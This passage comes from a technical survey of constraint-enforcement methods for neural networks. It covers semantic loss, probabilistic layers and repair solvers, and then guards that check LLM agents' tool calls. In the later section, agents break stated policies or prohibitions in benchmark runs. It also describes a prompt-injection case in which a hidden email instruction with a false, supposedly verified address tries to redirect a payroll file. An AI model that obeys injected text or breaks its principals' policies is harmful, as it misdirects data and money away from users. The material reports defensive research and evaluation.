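The output "Pay yes, Approved no" therefore fails under both the open-world and closed-world assumptions. The subset argument doesn't apply, because changing a yes to a no replaces a fact with its negation instead of just deleting it.

*Formal Reasoning with Learned Predicates* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) extends this idea to a whole ontology by attaching a yes/no classifier to every class and every relation. The classifiers fully determine which things belong to each class, so the axioms act as constraints and add no new members. In the paper's medical example, an axiom rules out pregnant men, but two classifiers may label the same patient pregnant and male. The method then discards the input, assuming that no real patient has that combination of attributes. This makes sense for answering queries about the domain in general,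 but a hospital treating a patient with those attributes should conclude that one of the classifiers is wrong.

Complete outputs also make it possible to detect when a network predicts too few labels. In *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia (2022) describes a requirement from ROAD-R, a dataset of driving videos, that everything the network detects must be a pedestrian, a car, a traffic light or one of seven other things. A prediction with no labels violates this requirement. Giunchiglia found that more than 90% of the predictions of the best models at the time violated at least one of the dataset's requirements, which suggests that the networks hadn't learned the requirements from the examples alone.

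### How a low score becomes a "no"

The network returns only scores, and a program usually turns those above 0.5 into "yes" and the rest into "no". A score of 0.25 for Approved may mean that the email says a manager refused the refund, or that it doesn't mention approval. The program records "no" in both cases, which is a closed-world assumption.

The shop could instead use two thresholds, with "yes" above 0.9, "no" below 0.1 and "undecided" in between. That would better reflect the network's uncertainty, but k would no longer be zero for many emails, and the two world assumptions would again give different results.

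Giunchiglia's own method makes the closed-world step explicit. Its rules have the form "if the network predicts these labels and does not predict those, then add this label". For example:

$$\text{Refund},\ \neg\text{Approved} \rightarrow \text{Hold}$$

Unlike a SWRL rule, this one can respond to a missing label. It fires whenever the network predicts Refund but not Approved. A layer on top of the network then adds the fewest labels needed to satisfy all the rules, in time that grows linearly with the number of rules. This requires the rules to be *stratified*, meaning that no label depends, even indirectly, on its own absence. The pair "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" breaks this condition. If the network predicts neither label, adding either one would satisfy both rules, and the rules don't determine which to add.

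Because this layer can only add labels, the direction of each rule matters. Suppose the shop's payment rule is "if Pay, then Approved". When the network predicts Pay without Approved, the layer satisfies the rule by adding Approved, and the refund goes out marked as approved although nobody approved it. The shop should therefore write its rules so that they add the cautious label, such as Hold.

A network also has to learn when to answer no. In an early experiment in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Under Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions* (2022), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained a network without teaching it this. The training data were 22 facts about direct subclass relations among 24 classes, such as "dog is a subclass of mammal". Three axioms, most importantly that the subclass relation is transitive, were meant to help the network work out the indirect relations.

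The network found every true relation, but fewer than half of the relations it predicted were correct. Nearly all its evidence was positive, so little of it counted against predicting a relation. The researchers then made a closed-world assumption and added every pair that is not a subclass relation as a negative example. With these examples, all the predicted relations were correct and the network missed only 7% of the true ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, rose from 0.64 to 0.97.

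The negative examples clearly helped, but this is weak evidence that the network had learned to reason. Listing the negatives requires first working out all the indirect relations, and the test covered all possible pairs, so the network had seen every "no" in the test during training. Prolog made no mistakes on the same task.

### A "yes" with no name behind it

Some labels refer to things that are not on the list of labels. Approved stands for the class ∃approvedBy.Manager, "has some manager as approver", but the network handles it like any other label. If the network predicts Approved, the output satisfies the rule and is complete as far as the labels go, but the manager's name is still missing from the record, as it was for the first refund.

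*DeepEL* (Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza, 2026) combines neural classification with reasoning in EL, a light description logic in which "has some" is one of the few ways to build a class. If the network predicted Approved, such a reasoner could use an ontology like the shop's to infer that an unnamed manager exists, as an OWL reasoner did.

To get a name, the shop can replace the single label with one for each manager:

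$$\text{Approved} \leftrightarrow \text{ApprovedByDana} \vee \text{ApprovedByErik}$$

The network can now output Approved only if it also outputs Dana or Erik. The rule relies on domain closure, the assumption that Dana and Erik are the only possible approvers. When a third manager joins, somebody has to add a label and retrain the network. The approach doesn't work at all for bank accounts, because the shop can't have a label for every account in the world.

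### Penalties during training

The gentler way to use a rule is to penalise the network during training for breaking it. The best-known penalty is *semantic loss*, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived from first principles. Let pᵢ be the network's score for label i, which we read as a probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to outputs satisfying the rules:

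$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\log \sum_{y \,\models\, T}\ \prod_{i:\,y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum covers every combination y of yes and no that satisfies T. If the network gives all its probability to allowed combinations, the sum is 1 and the penalty is zero. As the sum approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. During training, one adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual penalty for wrong answers. (Lazzari and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm and the minus sign. Minimising that version would reward violations.)

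Suppose the network gives one of the shop's emails a score of 0.8 for Pay and 0.25 for Approved. The third column shows the probabilities when the labels are treated as independent.

| Pay | Approved | Network alone | With violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| No | No | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The three allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.4, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Training can reduce it by lowering the score for Pay or raising the score for Approved. In this example, raising Approved is slightly more effective because a small increase adds 0.8 times its size to the total, while an equal decrease in Pay adds 0.75 times. The penalty by itself therefore pushes the network a little harder towards predicting approvals that aren't there, and only the correctly labelled emails in the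 training data counteract this.

Xu and colleagues developed the penalty mainly to help networks learn from unlabelled data, where an occasional violation of the constraint does no harm. For example, if every image shows exactly one kind of object, a network can learn from unlabelled images by being penalised when it does not clearly favour one kind. This gave results close to the best available on three standard image datasets.

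Semantic loss is computed only during training, so it can't prevent the trained network from answering "Pay yes, Approved no" for a new email.

### Layers that give violations zero probability

A *semantic probabilistic layer* removes the forbidden combinations from the output itself. In 2022, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed it as a final layer that fits on any neural network and guarantees consistent predictions. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) presents it as a combination of two parts: the network's own distribution q and a constraint c. In the simplest case, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't:

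$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\, c(y)$$

Here x is the email, and Z(x) is the total probability that the network gives to allowed combinations. Semantic loss uses the same sum in its penalty, −log Z(x). Minimizing this penalty increases Z(x), whereas the layer divides by Z(x).

In the last column of the table, "Pay yes, Approved no" has probability zero, and dividing the other three probabilities by 0.4 makes them add up to 1. The layer outputs the most probable combination, so it can never output a violation as long as at least one combination satisfies the rules. If none does, Z is zero, the division is undefined, and the program should hold the refund.

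In this example, though, the most probable allowed combination is "Pay yes, Approved yes". The network gave approval a probability of only 0.25, but it gave Pay a high enough probability that the layer changed Approved to "yes" rather than Pay to "no". The shop wanted the layer to withhold unapproved payments. Instead, the layer marks this one as approved, so the refund goes out without a manager's approval even though every output satisfies the rule.

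As with the approver's name in the SHACL check, the remedy is to take Approved from the approval system's log. If the log contains no approval, the first and third rows of the table drop out and the second is forbidden, so "Pay no, Approved no" has probability 1. If the log contains an approval, only the first and third rows remain, and Pay has its original probability of 0.8. Semantic probabilistic layers support this directly, because they let the user fix any label before computing the most probable combination.

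A low value of Z is also a useful warning. In the example, the network put 60% of its probability on a forbidden combination, which suggests that it had misread the email or that the email was unusual. The final output doesn't show this, so the shop could record Z for each refund and send those with low values to a person.

The same method can combine hard and soft rules. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) gives zero weight to combinations that violate the ontology and reduces the weight of the others for each soft preference they violate. The shop might have a hard rule about approvals and a soft rule that refunds usually go back to the account used for payment.

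### Turning rules into a circuit

With two labels, one can list all the combinations. With 50 labels there are about 10¹⁵, so programs *compile* the rules into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same sum without listing everything. For the shop's rule, the circuit is

$$Z = (1 - p_{\text{Pay}}) + p_{\text{Pay}} \cdot p_{\text{Approved}} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$$

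The first term covers both combinations without payment, because Approved doesn't matter in either. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains that this form suits neural networks because a program can evaluate the circuit from the bottom up to get the probability and differentiate it from the top down to train the network.

These methods originally took rules about labels, so they couldn't use an ontology directly. Lazzari and colleagues, whose work supplied the Dischord Records example, compile a whole description-logic ontology into a circuit. Their language, ALCI, has "and", "or", "not", "some", "only" and inverse relations, but no counting, so it can't express the shop's limit of one account per refund.

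The circuit covers two individuals at a time, for instance Fugazi and The Smiths. It has a yes/no variable for every relation that might hold between them, and one variable per individual for every class and every "some" or "only" expression in the ontology. The small music ontology, with two classes and two relations, needs 14 variables. The compiler starts with all pairs of descriptions that don't break an axiom by themselves. It then repeatedly removes pairs that depend on one it has already removed, until nothing changes.

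The compiler keeps a description that includes "has some manager as approver" as long as the axioms permit some pair in which a manager approves such a refund. The circuit therefore guarantees that an approver could exist, but it doesn't check whether the record names one.

### Consistent and still wrong

Lazzari and colleagues tested the circuit on artificial data. They generated an ontology with 10 mutually exclusive classes and 5 relations, and used the circuit to sample 100 individuals that obeyed the ontology. They then turned each individual into a cloud of noisy numerical observations, using four kinds of noise to make four datasets. For each dataset, a network trained on 1,000 samples had to identify the classes of two individuals and the relations between them. The table gives average percentages over three runs on 500 new samples. "Penalty" means semantic loss at the highest weight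 they tried, and "layer" means a semantic probabilistic layer.

| Noise | Consistent: plain network | Consistent: penalty | Consistent: layer | Exactly right: plain network | Exactly right: penalty | Exactly right: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 29.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| Random strengths | 30.7 | 98.5 | 100 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 50.0 |
| Wishart | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
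| Inverse Wishart | 13.3 | 99.8 | 100 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 29.1 |

(The Wishart distributions produce noise that is correlated between measurements.)

The layer's outputs satisfy the axioms 100% of the time by design, so this would hold on any data. The more informative result is that the layer also made the network more accurate, probably because it can represent how labels depend on one another. Even with the layer, the network got every label right in only 22% to 50% of cases. In the rest, its answer was wrong but satisfied every axiom, so a guard that checked it against the same ontology would have accepted it.

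Semantic loss almost eliminated violations but hardly changed how often the network was right. On the second dataset, 98.5% of outputs satisfied the constraint, but that rate would still mean 15 violations in every thousand, which is too many for a hard constraint on payments.

Some of the plain network's figures look doubtful. The correct answers came from the ontology's circuit, so an exactly right prediction should always be consistent with the ontology. On the Wishart dataset, the plain network was exactly right in 6.1% of cases but consistent in only 0.7%, and the inverse Wishart dataset has the same problem. The two figures can't both be accurate if they cover the same labels. The constrained layer is surely more consistent than the plain network, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

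In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the correct classes as background knowledge and left the network to predict only the relations, much as the shop would supply approvals from its log. This raised the plain network's consistency to between 69% and 89%. Semantic loss now made almost no difference, while the layer again reached 100%. The layer was exactly right more often than the plain network on three datasets and slightly less often on the fourth (46.2% against 46.9%). Reliable facts from outside the network thus prevented many of the violations that the penalty had prevented before, but only the layer eliminated them all.

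### Why large ontologies don't compile

The main obstacle to using this method is compilation. The number of clauses in the formula grows exponentially with the size of the ontology, and compilers can need time and memory exponential in the size of the formula. Lazzari and colleagues tried ontologies with 5 to 25 classes and 5 or 25 relations, and some failed to compile within ten minutes. The shop's four classes and two relations would be manageable, but schema.org is far larger than any ontology they tried.

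If compilation succeeds, the shop has to repeat it only when the ontology changes, as with SHAcOWL's rewriting. The circuit can check facts quickly because graphics processors are good at additions and multiplications. On large collections of facts, it was almost a thousand times faster than the reasoners HermiT and Pellet, although both handle richer languages. With fewer than 10,000 individuals, all the programs took less than a second.

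### Choosing which label to change

Newer layers avoid compiling the rules into one large circuit. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, found that semantic probabilistic layers and a successor of Giunchiglia's earlier method both guarantee valid outputs but do not scale to large problems. Their own layer settles the labels one at a time:

1. A programmer chooses an order for the labels.
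2. Before the network is in use, a program works out which values each label may take, given the values of the labels before it. It adds conditions to the earlier labels where necessary, so that no later label is ever left without a permitted value.
3. For each input, the layer goes through the labels in order and picks the permitted value with the highest score.

In one benchmark, a network must mark a connected path across a map from the game *Warcraft*. On 30-by-30 grids, the older exact methods ran out of time, and approximate methods produced a valid path in less than 7% of cases. CASPER produced a valid path every time. It also handled sums over 1,024 handwritten digits. On Sudoku, it solved 66% of boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best scalable alternative. Since its outputs always obey the rules, the other 34% must have been valid grids that didn't match the correct solution.

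The order of the labels determines whether the shop pays. If the layer sets Pay first, the score of 0.8 gives "yes", and the rule then forces Approved to be "yes" too. If it sets Approved first, the score of 0.25 gives "no", and the rule then forces Pay to be "no". Both orders always satisfy the rule, but only the second protects the shop's money. A programmer who thinks of the order as a technical setting could easily choose the first.

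One can also leave the network alone and correct its output with an exact solver. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, define this repair as the allowed output closest to the network's output ô for the input i:

$$\text{repair}(\hat{o}, i) = \underset{o' \text{ satisfying the rules for } i}{\arg\min} \; \lVert o' - \hat{o} \rVert_1$$

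For yes/no labels, the distance is the number of labels that the solver changes. In their tests, exact repair worked better than correction layers that use differentiable shortcuts. For the shop, however, two repairs are equally close. The solver can fix "Pay yes, Approved no" by changing Pay to no or Approved to yes, and each changes one label. To make the solver choose the first, the shop would have to forbid changes to Approved or give them much more weight than changes to Pay.

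In the same experiments, the most accurate model on tasks with yes/no labels had no access to the rules and almost never broke them, so the rules may not need to be built in. This was a sequential model, which chooses each label based on the ones before it and can therefore learn from data which labels go together. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and colleagues, 2025) had already combined this design with constraints, using them in training and enforcing them on the final output. The networks that broke the ROAD-R requirements in more than 90% of predictions are therefore a poor guide to what better architectures can learn. But the experiments used artificial data in which every example obeyed the rules, and a model that almost never breaks the rules still doesn't guarantee compliance. It seems sensible to use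 a sequential model for accuracy and an exact repair for the few violations that remain.

### Rules about numbers, and rules that conflict

The shop's policy on refunds above 500 euros involves an amount as well as labels and applies only to some inputs. Pal and Li (2026) built a layer for such rules in *DisjunctiveNet*. Each rule has the form "if the input is in this region, the output must be in one of these regions", where linear inequalities describe the output regions. The layer finds the point in the permitted regions that is closest to the network's output.

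One way to build rules into the output layer has an exact version and an approximate one. The exact version considers every combination of regions from the active rules, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of rules. The approximate version treats each rule separately and scales much better, but it doesn't guarantee that the output satisfies all the rules. In a simulated cooling system with up to seven rules, the exact version satisfied all the active rules for every sample, including samples unlike the training data, while training with penalties left many violations. The exact version took about 29 milliseconds per sample, compared with less than a thousandth of a millisecond for the plain network.

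In a second test, the layer classified blood cells by their gene activity, using biologists' rules about which genes indicate which cell types. The rules improved accuracy when there was little training data. With more data, the plain network became the most accurate, even though it broke the rules much more often. Some of the rules were presumably only rough guides, but a hard layer enforces every rule without exception.

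*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) applies the idea to controllers that must keep a moving machine in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The safe outputs may form several separate regions. One network proposes an action, a second estimates which region is nearest, and a final step moves the action into that region. If the second network picks the wrong region, the action is still safe but further from the original proposal than necessary. In simulations of a simple moving object, the controller never left the verified sets. The guarantee assumes that at least one safe region exists for every input.

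That assumption fails for the blood cells, because the biologists' rules sometimes contradict one another and no output can satisfy them all. In these cases Pal and Li switch the layer off, pass on the network's output unchanged, and exclude those samples when they calculate how often the layer satisfied the rules. This is reasonable for training a classifier on imperfect rules, but it would be a serious flaw in a payment system, because the constraint would disappear exactly when the rules conflicted. As with contradictory records, the shop's program should check for conflicting rules first and hold the refund if it finds any.

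A contradiction is easy to detect, but the layers can't detect when a network has attached the wrong meaning to a label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that such a network's outputs may still satisfy every constraint.

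## Guards around agents that use tools

In the examples so far, the shop's model has only written records and labels, and a separate program has paid the refunds. An *agent* is a language model that can also act by calling tools such as `pay_refund`. It reads a customer's message, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Some calls can't be undone, so the guard has to check each call before it runs. The shop also can't list every possible sequence of calls in advance, so it can't build the rules into an output layer as it could for Pay and Approved.

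### Between the agent and its tools

A language model only produces text. Another program finds the tool calls in that text and runs them, and the guard sits between those two steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as `pay_refund(r1)`.
2. The guard intercepts the call and looks up trusted facts, such as who is logged in and whether the approval log has an entry for r1.
3. The guard applies its rules to the call and these facts.
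4. If the rules allow the call, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives an error message with the reason, and can try something else.

Amazon has sold a guard of this kind since March 2026, when AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced it. A gateway checks every call that passes through it against policies written in the Cedar language. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policies would always deny. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, platinum customers get a bulk discount if they order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter. The model supplies the quantity in its call, so the policy can restrict that number but can't ensure that it's correct.

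A guard's effectiveness depends heavily on whether it checks the tool call itself. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to complete a verification step before changing any record. With no guard, the agent made 4.3% of its changes before verification. A second version tracked which phase the conversation had reached and limited the agent to that phase's actions. The agent still made 4.4% of its changes before verification, and task success fell from 46% to 20%. A third version checked for verification each time the agent called a tool that changes records. None of the agent's 467 changes came before verification, and it completed 49% of the tasks, statistically indistinguishable from the unguarded agent's 46%.

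*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for guaranteeing that a guard enforces its policy. Every action the policy covers must pass through the guard, and the facts the guard receives must be correct. The paper's guard, FORGE, fails the first condition if an agent can run code that opens a raw network connection, because FORGE monitors only the tools and web libraries its designers connected to it.

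### Which requirements a program can enforce

A guard also needs rules that are precise enough for a program to apply. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rules in 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. In 49, the agent gets no safety rules. Another 19 state only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. Seven state verifiable rules, and two of those have separate rules for each task. The remaining five don't give enough information to tell.

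Unstated rules can be impossible to reconstruct. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer should count as qualified in view of "recent discussions". In another task, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

All five benchmarks with general, verifiable rules concern agents that have a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues studied two of them in detail and added a third, MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that handle medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy, so they had language models write one. They excluded sentences that only give information or that no agent could act on, then judged whether a program could enforce each remaining requirement.

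| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable | Share of enforceable ones that validating the call covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 | 47% |

In total, a program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The researchers considered six kinds of check, which they illustrate with an airline's agent:

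| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| Validating the call | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this user |
| Fixed format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Confirmation by the program | Have ordinary code ask the user to confirm, instead of leaving this to the model |
| Fixed reply | After a cancellation, show a summary that the airline wrote in advance |
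| Order of calls | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep details of other passengers from reaching the agent |

The first four kinds are simple to build and are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Validating the call alone covers about two-thirds of the 93. The remaining five requirements, all medical, need one of the last two kinds, which take more engineering.

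The other 33 requirements, which none of these checks could enforce, are mostly of four kinds:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should stay neutral.
- **No invented information.** The agent should say nothing that didn't come from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent should ask about the customer first and the trip second.
- **Common sense.** The agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

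Some of these can be enforced in another form. An airline could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can check this easily, but it would frustrate anyone who writes "I want my money back". The airline could also split the booking between two agents, one for each step, so that the second can't start early.

The overall figure of 74% depends heavily on the medical policy. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the checks cover 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but the figures are more credible because they implemented most of the checks they counted. *LEANGUARD* (2026) provides similar evidence for τ²-bench. It uses 45 hand-reviewed rules to cover the part of the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies that a tool guard can enforce. The rules take 583 lines in the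 proof language Lean and govern 43 tools.

### A missing record counts as a no

Most of these checks compare a call with a database, and they normally treat a missing entry as false. This takes very little logic. The shop's policy on refunds above 500 euros, which OWL and SWRL could not express, is one condition in ordinary code:

```
def pay_refund(refund_id):
    refund = database.get(refund_id)
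    if refund.amount > 500 and not approval_log.has(refund_id):
        return "Held: no supervisor's signature on record"
    bank.pay(refund.account, refund.amount)
```

The expression `not approval_log.has` uses negation as failure. The program has no axiom from which to infer that an unnamed supervisor exists. The agent supplies only the refund's number, so it can't get past the check by leaving out the approver.

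FORGE uses the rule language Datalog, and Palumbo and colleagues state outright that it treats any fact it can't derive as false. One of their rules denies a protected action if no approval is on record. The shop's version would be:

```
Deny(a) :- PayRefund(a), Above500(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Datalog is more useful than a single condition when a fact depends on a chain of other facts. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each later step. If an agent reads an untrusted document and a secret file, two short recursive rules carry the labels "untrusted" and "secret" along this chain of influence, however long it is. A third rule then blocks any email with both labels from going to an outside address. This inference needs no description logic. With 32 agents running at once on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on FORGE's server.

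Even the check on the order of calls can be a lookup of this kind. To block other tools until the user has logged in, the guard searches its log for a successful login and, if it finds none, treats the user as not logged in.

As with the sanctions list, a missing record can let a call through. The airline's agent must not cancel a flight that the customer has already flown. If the guard blocks cancellations only for flights with the status "flown", it allows them whenever the database is late recording a departure, so the airline should require the status "not yet departed" instead.

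Another weakness of the ownership check is that the agent supplies the user's number. The original cancellation tool took only the ticket's number. Hong and colleagues added the user's number as a second argument, so that the guard could compare it with the ticket's owner. If the agent has looked up somebody else's ticket, it could copy the owner's number from there and pass the check. Taking the user's identity from the login session, as in AWS's discount policy, would prevent this.

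### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the guards. In both cases the agent had the whole policy in its instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no guard | Task success, no guard | Task success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
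| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the guard, violations fell to 0% everywhere. This follows from the design, because the same rules blocked calls and counted violations. If a rule misstated the policy, the guard and the score would be wrong in the same way. *NOMOS* (2026), which also turns written policies into checks on tool calls, uses a better measure. It counts violations with hand-written rules that are separate from those the guard enforces.

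Task success didn't fall, which is the more informative finding. The improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, while those on τ²-bench could be due to chance. The original version of MedAgentBench, which lets the agent write its own web requests, had more violations (39%) but also a higher success rate (64%), and the guard's advantage over it could also be due to chance. Replacing free-form requests with eight fixed tools therefore prevented many violations before anyone added a rule.

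Blocking a call can help an agent because the error message explains what went wrong, which gives the agent a chance to find a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. FORGE's results on τ²-bench with the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this explanation. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something, and success on those tasks rose by 31 percentage points. But Gemini's airline score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81%.

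These benchmarks favour guards because some of the simulated airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that breaks the rule also fails the task. AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, has no written policy, so a guard has to work out what the user's request permits. FORGE cut successful attacks on this benchmark from 14.1% to 0.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A company that can write down its rules should therefore expect a much smaller drop in task success than one whose agent takes arbitrary requests.

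Blocking also can't make an agent do something it has left out. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-management software, with 2,640 trials on tasks that included at least one prohibition. The agents broke a prohibition in 232 trials. In another 644, they respected every prohibition but failed some other requirement. A perfect guard could have prevented the violations, but it would have had nothing to block in the other 644 failed trials.

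### An ontology of actions and states

Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, make an ontology part of the guard. They designed it against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or another text that the agent will read. SecureGARD first assigns each tool call to a class of action. Its TBox then connects actions to states of the world through four relations, shown here with examples for the shop:

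- *requires*: paying a refund requires a manager's approval.
- *establishes*: a completed identity check establishes that the customer is verified.
- *invalidates*: changing the customer's bank account invalidates an earlier check of the account.
- *observes*: looking in the approval log can show whether there is an approval.

The ABox contains the states that SecureGARD has verified during the current task. If Req(x) is the set of states that an action x requires and V is the set of verified states, the missing requirements are

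$$M = \mathrm{Req}(x) \setminus V$$

The symbol ∖ means "everything in the first set that isn't in the second". SecureGARD returns "forbidden" if the action goes beyond what the user authorised. Otherwise it returns "waiting" if M contains anything and "ready" if M is empty.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. In an email, an attacker gives a false address for Dora and claims that somebody has already verified it. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and text in an email can't add a state to V, so the call has to wait. The ontology shows that a contact lookup can observe the missing state. The agent runs the lookup and finds that Dora's real address is different, so SecureGARD forbids the original call.

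This set difference is a closed-world test. A state that nobody has verified counts as missing, even if it holds. Given the axiom "every email has some verified recipient", an OWL reasoner would instead infer that an unnamed verified recipient exists, as it did with the manager for the shop's first refund. The relation *invalidates* also goes beyond OWL, because SecureGARD deletes a state from V once an action makes it out of date.

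The OWL reasoner HermiT has a role only before deployment, when the researchers revise the ontology. A language model, GPT-4o, studies summaries of training runs and proposes new axioms, such as "sending an email requires a verified recipient". A program accepts a proposal only if it meets four conditions:

1. Evidence from several independent tasks supports it.
2. HermiT finds the revised ontology consistent.
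3. A list of protected conclusions still follows.
4. The proposal doesn't conflict with a separate set of validation runs.

The second condition is probably the weakest. The axiom "paying a refund establishes a manager's approval" would be disastrous for the shop, but it doesn't contradict anything, so the evidence from training runs would have to exclude it.

### What stopped the attacks

SecureGARD recorded no successful attack on any of three benchmarks with either of two models.

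| Model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Ordinary task success, no defence | Ordinary task success, SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 27.3% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ASB | 49.1% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDojo | 2.8% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | ASB | 10.5% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn | 2.2% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

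With SecureGARD, ordinary task success fell in five of the six settings. It fell most on AgentDyn, where the environment changes and the agent meets unfamiliar tools. There, with Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD cut the attack success rate from 2.2% to zero, but task completion fell from nearly three-quarters to about a quarter. For most companies, the lost work would outweigh the added security. Other defences did even worse. CaMeL, which controls how information flows through an agent, also stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed no tasks. An attack success rate of zero is therefore little evidence that a defence is useful unless the task completion rate is also known.

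The guard sometimes helped the agent complete its assigned task while under attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, task success during attacks rose from 37.3% to 61.6%.

To find out which parts mattered, Xiong and colleagues removed them one at a time, again on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Part removed | Successful attacks | Change in ordinary task success | Change in task success under attack |
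|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – |
| Ontology reasoning about states | 0.21% | Not stated | −10.7 points |
| Rule tying actions to the user's goal | 1.7% | Slight rise | Fall |
| Recovery when a requirement is missing | 0% | −8.3 points | −9.8 points |
| Shared description of actions | Not stated | −34.1 points | −29.3 points |

The benchmark has 477 attacks, so 0.21% is a single successful attack and 1.7% is about eight. One attack is too few to show that reasoning about states made the agent safer. The rule about the user's goal seems to have helped more. It forbids any action that changes something unless the action serves the user's original request or an approved change of plan. Xiong and colleagues write it as an axiom in the ontology, but ordinary code enforces an equivalent rule when the agent runs.

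Most of the protection may have come from another part of SecureGARD, which processes the text of a tool's result before the agent sees it and can modify suspicious fields. It modified something in 421 of the 477 attacked runs. The agent then proposed an action that would serve the attacker in only 38 runs, although about 130 of the attacks had succeeded without any defence. The guard rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs. In 26 runs, one went through, but none of these runs achieved the attacker's aim. The researchers didn't test the agent with this text processing alone or with only the rest of SecureGARD, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the processing from the ontology's.

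The best evidence for the ontology comes from ASB, which Xiong and colleagues didn't use to develop it. With the initial ontology, 4.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. After the researchers added 24 axioms learned from AgentDojo, none did, and success on ordinary tasks fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. But each new axiom links a class of action to a state, so a programmer could store all 24 as rows in a table. The researchers didn't compare their ontology with such a table.

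They also repeated the 477 AgentDojo attacks with four random seeds, and again no attack succeeded in any of the 1,908 runs. They point out that this is not an absolute guarantee. The result is strong evidence about these attacks but weaker evidence about new ones.

### Turning axioms into tools

An ontology can also be the source of the tools themselves. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a set of tools from an ontology. An agent then uses these tools to record facts from chemistry papers in a knowledge graph, and it cannot write to the graph in any other way.

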